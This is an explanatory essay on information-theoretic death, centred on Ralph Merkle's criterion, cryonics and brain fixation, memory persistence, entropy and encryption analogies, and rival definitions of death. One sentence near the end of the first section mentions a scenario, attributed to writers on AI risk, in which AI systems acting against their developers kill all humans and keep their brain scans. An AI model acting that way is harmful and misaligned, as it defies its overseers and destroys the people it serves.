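# Information-theoretic death and the status of people who are stored but never revived

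## What it means to store a person without reviving them

Information-theoretic death occurs when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so thoroughly destroyed that nobody could infer what they were, even in principle. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle published the definition in 1992 in a paper on cryonics, the practice of storing legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Unlike older tests for death, the definition depends on whether these structures survive, which they can even after the heart stops and the brain goes electrically silent. A good enough method of preservation might keep them intact for centuries. Philosophers, doctors and advocates of preservation disagree about whether a person in that condition is alive, dead or suspended, and whether it matters if nobody ever revives them.

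*What Is Death?*, an excerpt from Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston's book *The Future Loves You*, describes minute by minute what happens in the brain of Alex, an engineer who has a cardiac arrest at home. She loses consciousness about fifteen seconds after her heart stops, because the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy and has almost no reserves. After about ninety seconds, her neurons can no longer send electrical signals. She passes the point after which present medicine could not restore her consciousness probably between five and twenty minutes after her heart stops.

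Nothing definitive happens to the structure of Alex's brain at that point. Her neurons have swollen a little and some of their internal machinery is damaged, but the junctions between them remain identifiable under a microscope for at least four hours, and often for most of a day. Molecular damage may begin before any damage is visible, and researchers have not yet measured its rate well. Suppose a team reaches her early in that window, pumps a chemical fixative through her blood vessels, and puts her brain into cold storage for three hundred years. Her heart has stopped and her brain is inactive, but its structure is more or less intact.

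Alex is now a stored person, meaning that only a record of her remains. The record is whatever holds the information about her while her mind is not running, in this case her preserved brain, though for someone else it could be a digital scan. Revival would mean restoring her thought and experience by repairing her body, building her a new one, or running a scan of her brain. Her keeper is whoever controls the record and decides whether to attempt revival. These definitions leave open whether she is alive.

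### Clinical, legal and information-theoretic death

Part of the difficulty is that "dead" has at least three senses, and Alex does not get the same verdict in all of them.

Clinical death, the stopping of heartbeat and breathing, is sometimes reversible, and surgeons deliberately induce a very similar state. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool a patient to roughly 20 °C and stop the circulation so that they can operate on the major blood vessels. The patient has no heartbeat during this time but is not considered dead. NYU Langone Health's *Conscious Awareness During Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* describes the procedure as one that "biologically mimics clinical death", with a very high survival rate.

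Legal death is the status a person has once they have been declared to meet the law's conditions for death. Most jurisdictions require the irreversible loss of circulation or of all brain function, and leave the details to accepted medical standards. But a person's legal status doesn't always match the condition of their body. Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death* gives the example of a sailor lost at sea who survives on a deserted island, and whom the authorities may declare legally dead although he is not clinically dead. Merkle also describes a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order, who is clinically dead when the heart stops and whom a doctor can then pronounce legally dead, even though resuscitation would have worked.

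Merkle's example of information-theoretic death is a person who has a heart attack and is then cremated. Burning the brain and stirring the ashes leaves nothing from which anyone could work out what the person remembered. Merkle's 1992 wording referred to the destruction of a person's "memories, personality, hopes, dreams, etc."; the current wording mentions only the structures that encode memory and personality. Under both versions, the test is whether recovery is possible in principle, which depends only on the state of the brain and the laws of physics, not on the equipment in any existing hospital. This makes the criterion stable, unlike the other two criteria, but also very hard to apply, since nobody today can say exactly how much damage a future technology could overcome.

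Alex is clinically dead within about a minute and legally dead once a doctor pronounces her dead. Whether she is dead in the information-theoretic sense depends on how well the fixative preserved her brain, which no one can yet check. Information-theoretic death can also come first. If a brain decomposes inside a body on a ventilator, the person may be dead in Merkle's sense before anyone signs a death certificate.

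### Why a silent brain can still hold memories

All of this assumes that memories can persist without continuous neural activity. If they lasted only as long as the relevant neurons kept firing, Alex's would have vanished in the first two minutes, leaving nothing to store.

The usual account in neuroscience is that experience forms long-term memories by changing which neurons connect and how strongly. Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. Recall is an activity in which signals run through this network in a pattern that depends on those changes. Between recalls, the altered connections are the memory. Laboratories study a small version of this, called long-term potentiation, in slices of brain tissue. An experimenter stimulates a bundle of fibres with a rapid burst of pulses, and an hour later a single pulse down the same fibres still evokes a stronger response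 than it did before the burst.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025), and 70.5% agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than finer molecular detail. They agreed much less on which features store memories. Respondents mostly thought that one could ignore the atomic composition of biomolecules but not cell structures about 500 nanometres across, and no clear view emerged on the scales in between. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the situation with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but nobody has found the equivalent unit for memory.

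Some evidence that memories persist as structure comes from drugs that block protein production. Such a drug disrupts the formation of a memory if given during training or shortly afterwards, but it has no effect on recall if given six or more days later, which suggests that the necessary structure has been built by then.

The surgical patients supply more direct evidence that long-term memory does not need continuous brain activity. As surgeons cool the brain, its electrical activity breaks into bursts separated by longer and longer silences until the recording goes flat, and rewarming reverses the sequence (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022, *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a review of 40 studies). Patients whose recordings went flat still remember their past when they wake. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients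 With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009) questioned 29 people in intellectually demanding jobs after operations in which surgeons stopped their circulation for an average of 27 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", the patients rated themselves 3.01 and their informants, usually a spouse, rated them 3.00. The ratings for patients who had similar surgery without the arrest were 3.09 and 3.03. The sample is small, 16 of the 45 people contacted never replied, and a questionnaire would miss subtle losses, though it would detect a loss as large as an engineer forgetting engineering.

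But the procedure is risky. The studies in McDevitt and colleagues' review report neurological problems, from confusion to paralysis, in 0 to 21% of patients. Brain activity also does not always stop completely. According to WFSA's training text *Cardiothoracic Anaesthesia*, 60% of patients have a flat recording at 18 °C and 99% at 12.5 °C. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) got usable recordings from nine patients. Three showed slow waves like those found in sleep while their blood was not circulating. The other six recordings were flat throughout the arrest, apart from some artefacts.

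Cold also changes the brain's structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding that the tiny spines on which many synapses sit disappear from hippocampal neurons in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming. Since patients keep their memories through deep cooling, and something has to determine where the spines regrow, the spines visible at a given moment may not be the only thing that stores a memory.

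Short-term memory, however, probably does depend on ongoing activity and unstable states of the cells, so a revived Alex would be unlikely to remember her last minutes on the couch. The claim is only that her earlier memories could survive the pause.

### What a record can be, and what revival would take

The best record would be a cooled body that someone knows how to rewarm. Revival would then require rewarming the body, restarting the circulation, and curing whatever was killing the patient. This is possible in humans for minutes, but not for years. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the longest the nervous system can safely tolerate stopped circulation. The furthest anyone has got with adult brain tissue is in mice. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026)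 stopped all molecular motion in slices of hippocampus by turning them to glass, and recovered electrical activity, including long-term potentiation, after rewarming.

Cryonics aims to bring a whole person to the same glassy state, but no one knows how to revive someone from it. Technicians replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze compounds, because ice tears cell membranes. They then cool the body or the head until chemical reactions practically stop. Reviving the person would mean removing the antifreeze, repairing the damage from the compounds, any ice and the period before cooling began, and then treating the original disease.

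A chemically fixed brain, like Alex's, is further from being alive by ordinary standards but in some respects better preserved. Aldehydes such as glutaraldehyde form bridges between neighbouring proteins and lock most of them in place within minutes, which kills the cells by any current measure of viability. The team can then keep the brain in a jar of preservative, as research collections already do with tens of thousands of brains, or add antifreeze and store it cold. Fixation followed by cold storage with antifreeze is called aldehyde-stabilized preservation. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published the method in 2015 as "aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation", with storage at −135 °C.

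McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, describe two routes back from fixation. One is molecular repair, in which a machine small enough to work inside cells would have to find each artificial crosslink, distinguish it from similar natural bonds, cut it, and remove the aldehyde, across an entire brain. They say this is impossible today and a long way off, but they consider it physically possible because enzymes in living cells already undo some crosslinks.

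The other route is to scan the brain instead of restarting the tissue. A laboratory would section the brain, image the slices in molecular detail, and use software to infer the brain's structure before death and preservation damaged it. The resulting digital scan is itself a record, which can stay on a disk indefinitely with nothing running. Revival from a scan means emulation, a computer process that reproduces how that particular brain works, connected to either a machine body or a simulated one. In Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' autumn 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist gave a 50% chance of a human emulation by about 2125 and a 10% chance by 2075.

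Each of these records needs looking after, although a fixed brain in a jar needs much less care than a frozen one. Several early cryonics organisations were so badly run that the bodies in their care thawed and decomposed. Those people had already been legally dead for years, so their legal status did not change. But if their brains had still held the information until then, they died in Merkle's sense when the thawed tissue decomposed.

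### Three answers, and where they part

On one view, which is roughly Merkle's, Alex is not dead. As long as someone could in principle infer her memories and personality from what remains, she is a patient waiting for a treatment that does not exist yet.

Another answer is that Alex is dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives example definitions of death such as the irreversible end of an organism's integrated functioning and the irreversible loss of personhood. Someone who holds either definition can say that Alex meets it and that her brain is a well-preserved part of a corpse.

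The remaining answer is that a stored person is neither alive nor dead. She may belong in what the Encyclopedia calls a "neutral zone" between life and death.

People who give different answers are often disagreeing about different things. Some of the disagreement is about whether preservation keeps the information that matters. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) says it is unresolved whether preserved structure would be enough for memory, let alone personal identity. If it is not enough, Alex is dead by Merkle's own criterion, and those who call her a patient have to stop doing so. The result makes no difference to the view of someone who thinks she died as an organism.

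People also disagree about whether a scan of a brain has the same status as the preserved brain. Alex's fixed brain is the organ she thought with. A scan is a description of that organ, which a technician could copy many times, and the slicing that produced it may have destroyed the original. Someone could consider a frozen Alex still a patient but consider the file only a detailed description of a dead woman. It is equally possible to believe that if the information is what counts, it doesn't matter whether it is stored in a brain or a file.

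Alex might never be revived, because her keeper might run out of money, lose interest, or decide against it. Her condition would then be permanent, since nobody will restore her, but not irreversible, since somebody could have. If the building burns down after three centuries, it is not obvious whether she died in the fire after a long suspension or had already died on the couch. The same question applies to everyone in a scenario that some writers on AI risk have described, where AI systems acting against their developers' intentions kill all humans and keep the brain scans.

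## The view that a person is not dead while the information survives

Merkle introduced the information-theoretic criterion in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), a *Medical Hypotheses* article about whether future medicine could repair frozen tissue. The criterion specifies both when a person is dead and when they are not. If enough of the brain remains for someone to infer the memory and personality, and so in principle to restore the person, then in Merkle's original wording "the person is not dead".

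The idea predates the term "information-theoretic death". In a longer version of the article, Merkle (1994) acknowledges that cryonicists already knew similar or identical definitions, and *Defining Death*, an essay on brain preservation, traces the term "total death" back to at least 1975. Thomas Donaldson (1990), in *Prospects of a Cure for “Death”*, treated death as a name for many different conditions that the medicine of a particular era can't treat. He thought each might one day get its own cure, as with cancers. He also explained why a cure would have to save more than the body. A laboratory could in principle grow a whole human being from a few scraps of skin, but this would be a twin with no memory of the original's life.

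### Merkle's case for a new criterion

In 1960, doctors reported that 70% of 20 patients had survived cardiac arrest, partly because of chest compressions. *Defining Death* uses the study to show that the line between life and death moves, since patients in the same physical condition a decade earlier would have been pronounced dead. Merkle concludes that the usual criteria for death are only a summary of symptoms that have resisted available treatment. He quotes the ethicist Robert Veatch, who noted that most of the data behind such criteria show that patients' hearts soon stop or that the patients don't recover, which doesn't quite establish that they have irreversibly lost brain function.

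These criteria work well for predicting whether present medicine will fail, but they don't help when the treatment is a century away. For that case, Merkle wanted a criterion that no future invention could overturn, and he proposed whether the information in the brain survives. Even surgeons with machines that could put any molecule anywhere couldn't repair a brain without knowing where its molecules belonged.

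Merkle gives the example of a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but its files survive in the pattern of magnetisation on the disk, and a sufficiently patient technician could recover them. If someone dissolved the computer in acid instead, no one could recover the files. He thinks that clinical death is like switching the computer off, or at worst like the fall, and that only information-theoretic death is like the acid.

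The comparison shows that losing function is different from losing information, but not that "dead" should mean the loss of information. One could reply that whether a person is dead depends on what medicine can do, just as whether an infection is fatal depends on whether there are antibiotics.

Merkle has an argument to bridge this gap. When someone loses a great deal of memory or mental function, people say that they "aren't themselves". Merkle says people hesitate to call a patient in a persistent vegetative state "dead" mostly because they hope that the memories and personality are still there. If doctors could show that the underlying structures were gone, he argues, everyone would give up hope and declare the patient dead. But it is doubtful that people think this way. Patients in a vegetative state usually breathe without a machine, and the law counts them as alive however bad the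 prognosis. *Defining Death* argues more directly that people should accept that a patient whose brain can never regain consciousness is dead, and admits that some will find this hard.

The criterion depends on a prior view about what a person is. Merkle's premises are that a particular brain defines a mind, that the brain is a physical object, and that a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size. He concludes that a digital description can capture a mind completely, much as an MP3 file captures a piece of music. Someone who thinks that people are living organisms will reject the first premise, and the argument about computers and acid will not persuade them otherwise.

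Even for someone who accepts all this, "not dead" is a weaker claim than "alive". If Alex's fixed brain still determines what she remembered, Merkle's definition implies only that she has not died. By most ordinary tests she isn't living either, since she has no metabolism and no experience. *Defining Death* allows for this by defining human life as certain spontaneous patterns of electrical and chemical activity in the brain. On that definition, Alex's life has paused but not ended. Merkle calls people in her position patients, partly for a moral reason, since he describes death as the point at which the obligation to look after a patient stops. On this account, saying that Alex is not dead largely means that her keeper still has duties towards her.

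### A damaged brain as a coded message

Merkle (1994), in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compared a damaged brain to an encrypted message to examine how much damage would destroy the information. Encryption uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one, and codebreakers try to recover the original without the key. In the comparison, the healthy brain is the readable message, the damaged brain is the unreadable one, and lack of blood flow, antifreeze compounds and freezing did the encrypting. On this view, a person is dead if no codebreaker could ever work back from the damaged brain to the healthy one.

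Merkle's worked example is a rotor, a component of the cipher machines of the Second World War. It is a disc about the shape of an ice-hockey puck with 26 electrical contacts on each face, and a wire inside joins each contact on one face to one contact on the other. Merkle shrinks the alphabet to five letters. His rotor turns A into C, B into A, C into E, leaves D alone, and turns E into B. A codebreaker can describe it with a table of probabilities that has a row for each plaintext letter and a column for each ciphertext letter. Someone who knew all the wiring would enter a 1 where each letter's wire comes out and 0 everywhere else. Someone who knew nothing would write 0.2 in every cell, meaning that each letter is equally likely to become any of the five. A codebreaker who had discovered only that E becomes B would be in between:

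| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **B** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **C** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **D** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **E** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table describes what the codebreaker knows, which is very useful, but no real rotor has wires that go a quarter of the way to four places.

A machine with three full-sized rotors has more than 10^79 possible wirings, so nobody can try them all. Guessing a wiring and improving the guess doesn't work either, because a wiring that is almost right can produce a very different message. Instead, the codebreaker works with probabilities, making one connection slightly more likely, deciphering the whole message with the adjusted probabilities, and checking how often each letter comes up. In English, E is much more common than B, so if the letter frequencies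 have become more uneven, the change was probably a good one. Merkle compares this to a game of hide-and-seek in which someone tells you whether you are getting warmer. The technique, maximum likelihood estimation, looks for the hidden arrangement that makes the observed evidence most probable. By the late 1970s, codebreakers had used it on a rather small computer to defeat three-rotor machines.

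To apply the technique to a brain, Merkle assumes that some future instrument has recorded the position of essentially every atom in the frozen tissue. He allows 100 bits per atom and calculates that a memory device somewhat larger than a cubic metre could hold the result. Software then identifies the local structure, such as which neurons a synapse joins. There would usually be only one plausible reading of well-preserved tissue, but if the tissue is badly preserved, an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, might lead to either of two targets. The software records a probability for each target, like the entries in the rotor table, and doesn't have to choose between them at this stage.

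Evidence from elsewhere in the brain then has to settle the matter. Merkle uses the example of vision, where neuroscientists know fairly well how the brain's primary visual area responds to particular sights, such as a spot of light or a moving line. The investigators would simulate the reconstructed circuits' response to a moving line. If the response was wrong, they would adjust the probabilities slightly and try again. Merkle thinks brains have plenty of the redundancy this requires, since infant brains use it to wire themselves. Their first connections are rough, and a growing neuron can detect from local activity that it is badly connected. It then changes shape or dies, as roughly half of them do.

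Archaeologists have since succeeded with the same kind of inference. *Reading the Unreadable*, an essay in favour of cryonics, describes the scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in the year 79. Attempts to unroll them usually damaged or destroyed them. In 2023 and 2024, prize-winning teams used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages of Greek philosophy from a scroll that nobody had opened. This was possible partly because Greek is predictable, so a model that produced gibberish had to be wrong.

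But nobody knows how Alex's brain encoded her memories, and the scrolls would have been much harder to read if nobody had known Greek. This is a problem for Merkle's example too. Visual circuits do much the same job in everyone, so a reconstruction that responds properly to moving lines might be almost anybody's visual system. Suppose Alex's ambiguous axon helped to encode whether her childhood dog was brown or black. Both reconstructions would see perfectly well and remember a dog, and no general knowledge about brains could show which was right. The most predictable features of a brain are the ones it shares with other brains, and these matter least to whether the revived person is Alex.

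Merkle's best available answer is that a brain may store each memory many times over. He cites an estimate, based on tests of what people remember, that human long-term memory holds only about 10^9 bits, excluding skills such as riding a bicycle. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, which would leave a million for each bit. If 10% of Alex's synapses were unreadable at random, each bit would still have about 900,000 readable ones. But the same article quotes a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak that the cortex could store 10^13 bits at one bit per synapse, which would leave no spare copies. Both figures can be true, because Cherniak was estimating capacity and the lower figure is an estimate of what people retain. Even so, a low total does not prove that the brain makes copies, because the other synapses could be doing something else.

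### The criterion in bits

Merkle argues in terms of inference and doesn't reduce the criterion to a formula. The following proposal is new and uses the standard notation of information theory, and Merkle might not accept it.

Let X be Alex's identity-relevant structure, meaning the arrangement of whatever brain features encoded her memory and personality just before her heart stopped. Let Y be her remains, including everything that any physically possible measurement could reveal about them. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone examines the remains, measured in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities for X, the entropy is log₂ N, so two equally likely possibilities give one bit. In general, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum is over all of them.

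H(X|Y), read as "the entropy of X given Y", is the uncertainty about X left after someone has examined the remains as thoroughly as physics allows. It is an average over all the remains that might have resulted, but what matters to Alex is the uncertainty given the remains she actually left.

The five-letter rotor can be wired in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so a codebreaker who knows nothing about the wiring faces log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of uncertainty. Discovering that E leads to B leaves 24 possible wirings, or about 4.6 bits. Discovering two more wires leaves two possible wirings, or exactly 1 bit. A fourth wire settles the rest, because the last contact has only one place left to go.

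An axon with two equally likely targets leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If testing the simulated brain raises the probability of one target to 99%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.08 bits. A thousand such axons leave 1,000 bits if each could have gone either way independently of the others, which means 2^1000 candidate brains. But if all thousand belong to one bundle that must have gone entirely to one target or the other, they leave only 1 bit in total. Merkle calls this dependence redundancy.

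When H(X|Y) is zero, the remains determine every relevant fact about Alex. When it equals H(X), an investigator could learn nothing about her from the remains and would have to guess from general knowledge of human beings, which is close to the situation after cremation. Under the proposal, a person is dead in the information-theoretic sense when H(X|Y) is large enough, and how large it must be is a separate problem.

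On this formulation, damage counts as loss only if two or more different brains could have ended up in the same state. A process could move every molecule in Alex's head and still leave H(X|Y) at zero, provided that different starting states always led to distinguishable results. Many objections to cryonics don't address this kind of loss. *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, a critique that finds Merkle's case wanting in several basic ways, begins with the chemistry of repairing tissue while it is still frozen. If the critique is right about the chemistry, one route to revival is closed, but H(X|Y) hasn't changed. To show that freezing kills in Merkle's sense, a critic would have to show that it can make two brains with different memories indistinguishable. Whether existing methods do this has to be settled by experiment.

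The formula also shows that Merkle's definition leaves both X and Y unsettled. Nobody can yet say which features belong in X, as the survey of neuroscientists showed. As for Y, *Defining Death* mentions that reviving someone whose brain had liquefied would require outside information, such as detailed recordings of her neurons made while she was alive. If Y includes those recordings, Alex might not be dead even with nothing left of her brain, but if Y is only her body, she is dead even though a detailed record of her exists. Merkle's wording refers to structures in the brain, which suggests the narrower choice, but his premise that a digital description can capture a mind suggests the wider one.

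### If physics is reversible, nobody ever dies

Merkle's codebreaking paper relies on the laws of physics being reversible. Under these laws, the complete final state of a system determines its earlier state, so freezing a brain should not erase any information. But the same argument would apply to cremation. The ash, smoke and heat would together still determine everything the person had remembered, so nobody in history would be dead by Merkle's criterion.

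Merkle replies that reversibility strictly holds only for a closed system. A freezing or burning body exchanges heat with its surroundings, which mixes random motion from outside into the original structure, and the codebreaker has no record of that noise. The information still exists in the universe, but it can no longer be recovered from the remains alone. If X is the original structure, Y the remains, and E the relevant state of the surroundings, H(X|Y,E) can be zero while H(X|Y) is very large.

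Eugene Leitl (2000), in the mailing-list post *RE: Why Cryonics*, accused Merkle of assuming a deterministic process without dissipation "despite dramatic evidence to the contrary". This isn't quite fair, since Merkle's paper does mention the noise, but Leitl has identified a real problem. Merkle treats the noise as one more unknown key for the codebreaker to defeat, and codebreakers can only do that when the message has enough redundancy to outweigh the randomness, which it sometimes doesn't. If someone puts a drop of ink into the left or right side of a glass of water, by the next day the water is the same pale colour throughout, and examining the glass alone won't show which side it was. *Defining Death* similarly says that inferring a liquefied brain's earlier state by reversing diffusion is impossible.

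According to known physics, cremation remains fatal even if "in principle" allows someone to collect the surroundings as well. Some of the heat leaves as infrared light, much of which escapes into space, and nobody who starts later can catch up with it. Merkle accepts that this conclusion depends on known physics, and says that if some kinds of time travel were feasible, people who are dead by today's understanding of the criterion could be recovered.

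### Recoverable in principle but impossible to compute

H(X|Y) measures how far the remains determine the original, regardless of how hard the original is to work out. The product of two prime numbers determines both primes, so their entropy given the product is zero (ignoring the order), but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Merkle helped to invent public-key cryptography, which relies on problems of this kind. Similarly, the remains of a badly damaged brain might determine exactly one original, but finding it might take longer than the stars will last.

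Merkle estimates that solar energy will eventually become so cheap that less than $10,000 worth could power 10^37 logic operations. Spread over three years, this is about the raw computing power of ten trillion human brains. He imagines dividing the brain into cubes 5 thousandths of a millimetre across, smaller than a typical cell, with the equivalent of one human analyst working full time on each cube for all three years.

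Still, 10^37 operations is only about 2^123. Each axon with two possible targets doubles the number of candidate brains, so a blind search would exhaust the budget on a brain with 123 ambiguous axons, even if testing a candidate took only one operation. Spending a thousand times as much on electricity would extend the search to only about ten more axons. Whether a larger search is feasible depends on whether it gets feedback along the way. Investigators could resolve a billion axons without great difficulty if they could check each one more or less separately, but 130 would be too many if they could recognize a correct candidate only when every axon was right.

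Merkle replies that the difficult cases should be rare. In his experience of codebreaking, methods of this kind usually succeed or fail completely, depending on whether there is enough information to make a first improvement. He quotes research by Tad Hogg and colleagues on puzzles in which many conditions must hold at once. The hardest ones cluster near an abrupt transition, where there are barely enough conditions to determine a solution. By this standard, a well-preserved brain would be easy to reconstruct because it would supply far more evidence than necessary, while an obliterated one would be impossible because too little information would remain. Only a narrow range of damage between these extremes would leave enough information to determine the original brain but make it impossible to compute. This is encouraging, but the results describe the average difficulty of such puzzles, and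 it is unknown whether reconstructing a brain is like solving them.

For someone within that narrow range, the definition needs a more precise meaning of "in principle" than Merkle gives. Read purely as a claim about information, it implies that she is not dead, although no machine will ever recover that information. Alternatively, "in principle" could mean that the recovery must be possible with the matter, energy and time available in the universe. The second reading fits better with Merkle's purpose, which was to identify the condition that no technology could reverse, however advanced. Its drawback is that whether a person is dead would depend partly on unproved mathematics about how fast any computer can solve a given problem.

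### How much loss is too much

Memories usually vanish gradually. Suppose that Alex had recovered from her cardiac arrest and lived to eighty-five with advanced Alzheimer's disease, and that her brain was then preserved perfectly. If X is the structure she had on the day of preservation, H(X|Y) is zero and she is not dead, although most of what she once knew is gone. But if X is the structure she had at sixty, H(X|Y) is large, and she may have died years before the preservation, while she was still conscious.

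*Defining Death* describes death as a process that can begin years before the legal declaration, but it also says that anyone who is conscious is clearly alive. These claims are compatible if a conscious person counts as alive no matter how much they have forgotten, and surviving information determines whether someone is dead only after brain activity has stopped. Merkle's definition doesn't include a rule like this, and it probably needs one.

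The view also needs to allow for some error, because requiring H(X|Y) to be exactly zero would be unreasonable. Merkle points out that about one in every 10,000 amino acids that living cells add to a growing protein is the wrong one, and he would ignore errors on that scale. *Defining Death* borrows a standard from the philosopher Derek Parfit called ordinary survival, which is the continuity people have after a night's sleep or an anaesthetic. It is therefore more useful to ask whether someone could use the remains to build a brain that was close enough than whether the remains settle every detail of X. Counting lost bits isn't enough to answer this, because Alex might not mind losing a thousand bits about her sleeping rhythm but might mind losing a thousand about her children.

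The essay's example is a person's sleeping rhythm, which may depend on details too delicate to preserve, so a revived person might be given a standard human one. Some people would mind this and others would be delighted, so the essay suggests letting each person decide in advance which losses would count as their death. This is humane, but it is open to one of Merkle's own objections to the ordinary concept of death, which was that whether someone is dead depends partly on the patient's wishes. If people could set their own thresholds, one of two people stored with identical brain damage could count as dead while the other did not.

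A better reply is that a criterion can be useful without being sharp. Cremation is on one side of any reasonable threshold, and a brain fixed within minutes, if the method works, is on the other. Merkle's language suggests that he would put the line close to total loss, since he speaks of structures "obliterated beyond recognition". He also discusses a patient in whom a fluid-filled cavity had replaced about four-fifths of the brain tissue. He says that preserving that brain would not be productive, but he doesn't quite say that the patient was already dead. For the people in between, the right verdict may be that they have partly died. That verdict would be of little use in law or everyday speech, but physics doesn't rule it out.

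### A scan whose key is gone

Now suppose that Alex's record is a digital scan. Her keeper encrypts it for privacy and then destroys the key. The disk is undamaged, but nobody can read it. Whether Alex has died depends on the type of encryption.

A one-time pad uses a random key as long as the message itself, and uses it only once. Take a single bit, where 0 means Alex's axon goes to the left-hand target and 1 means it goes to the right. The keeper tosses a coin, leaves the digit alone on heads, swaps it on tails, and stores the result on a disk. Someone who later finds a 1 on the disk knows that the original was 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Both are equally likely, so the finder learns nothing about the original from the stored digit. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that the same is true of a message of any length.

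If the file on the disk is encrypted with a one-time pad and the keeper has no key, it is equally consistent with Alex's brain, her neighbour's brain and any other scan of the same size. H(X|Y) equals H(X), as if the disk were blank. By Merkle's criterion she is dead, even though the keeper's file is intact. If a second keeper has a copy of the key, neither keeper alone has any information about her, but together they have all of it, and a fire at either building would kill her.

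This assumes the key is really gone. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk, and Merkle notes that the US Department of Defense required the physical destruction of any media that had held top secret information. A key that someone could reconstruct from a discarded drive still counts as part of Y.

An ordinary modern cipher is different, because its key is short, typically 256 bits, however long the message. Nearly all of the 2^256 (about 10^77) possible keys would turn the file into noise, and almost certainly only one would turn it into a description of a human brain. The encrypted file therefore determines the scan, and H(X|Y) is practically zero. Even if the scan had no recognisable pattern, encryption could add at most 256 bits of uncertainty, because anyone who learned the key could recover the whole scan. In terms of information, Alex is almost as well preserved as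 she was before the keeper encrypted her.

In practice Alex may be as unreachable as with the one-time pad, because trying every key would take at least 10^40 times the computing budget that Merkle set aside for repairing a brain. Merkle could reply that people have often wrongly believed ciphers to be unbreakable, as the Germans did with Enigma, and that a later codebreaker might find a shortcut. On the purely informational reading of "in principle", Alex is not dead even if no one finds a shortcut. If recovery has to be physically achievable, whether she is dead depends on whether a good enough shortcut exists. If none does, she died when her keeper destroyed the key.

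## The view that a stored person is dead

By ordinary standards, Alex is dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven features that count towards an organism being dead: unconsciousness, no spontaneous effort to breathe, no heartbeat, inertness, no integrated bodily functions, no ability to grow, and physical decay. Alex has all of them except decay, which the fixative and the cold prevent. Merkle's view implies that any donor whose brain was in good enough condition when it was stored has not died, but hardly anyone thinks of the donors whose brains are in research collections as patients.

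Philosophers have offered two definitions of death that explain why these symptoms matter, which is a reply to Merkle if he objects that this is only another list of symptoms. One definition is based on the view that a human being is an animal, and the other on the view that a human being is a subject of experience.

### The end of the organism

According to the organism view, a human being is a living animal and dies in the same sense as a dog or an oak tree. Its standard definition of death is the "irreversible cessation of the integrated functioning of the organism as a whole". Integrated functioning means that the organs work together to sustain the body. The lungs supply the oxygen that the heart needs, the heart pumps blood through the kidneys, and the brain adjusts heart rate and breathing. An organism can survive the loss of a part, as someone with a gangrenous foot does, and a part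 can outlast the organism, as when a donor's kidney works for years after the donor's death.

Some philosophers express the same idea in terms of entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. A living body uses energy to counteract this tendency, and it has died when it can no longer restore its own internal balance. The fixative and the cold keep Alex's brain from becoming disordered, but the brain itself does nothing to prevent this. A stuffed bear in a museum keeps its shape for similar reasons. Besides, her keeper has only her brain, and a brain on its own is arguably not a human animal.

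The definition needs refining because a body can stop functioning without dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes death as the loss of a capacity. An organism is alive as long as its molecules have the capacity for "vital activities", even if those activities have stopped for now. In these activities, the molecules work together to take in new material, discard old material and maintain the form of the whole, guided by information that some of them, such as DNA, carry. A frozen embryo is almost completely inactive, but it isn't dead, because it only has to be warmed to start again.

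The same article describes a Corpse Reanimator, a machine that moves the molecules of a corpse back to their positions before death and restarts the vital activities. The corpse had lost its capacity for those activities and the machine restores it, so the machine brings a dead creature back to life. Repairing Alex's brain would be much the same, since her neurons couldn't fire until something undid the fixative's crosslinks. By this definition she is dead, however accurately the positions of her molecules record what she was like.

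The organism view is less clear about when people die. Oderberg (2019), in *Death, unity, and the brain*, argues that an organism is either a whole or not, so death happens in an instant, but nobody can observe that instant. Only decomposition shows for certain that it has passed. He concludes that every organ donor whom doctors have declared dead since the 1950s was very probably still alive. By the same reasoning, a cryonics patient might be alive when technicians begin cooling a few minutes after the heart stops, and preservation then prevents the decomposition that would confirm death. This makes little difference for Alex, because the fixative would have killed her if the cardiac arrest hadn't.

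### The end of the capacity for experience

Other philosophers think that a human life depends on the mind. On their view, usually called the higher-brain approach, a person has died once the loss of their capacity to be conscious is irreversible. Any subjective experience counts as being conscious, even a dream. People have this capacity as long as they have the brain machinery that awareness requires, so people in dreamless sleep or a temporary coma are alive.

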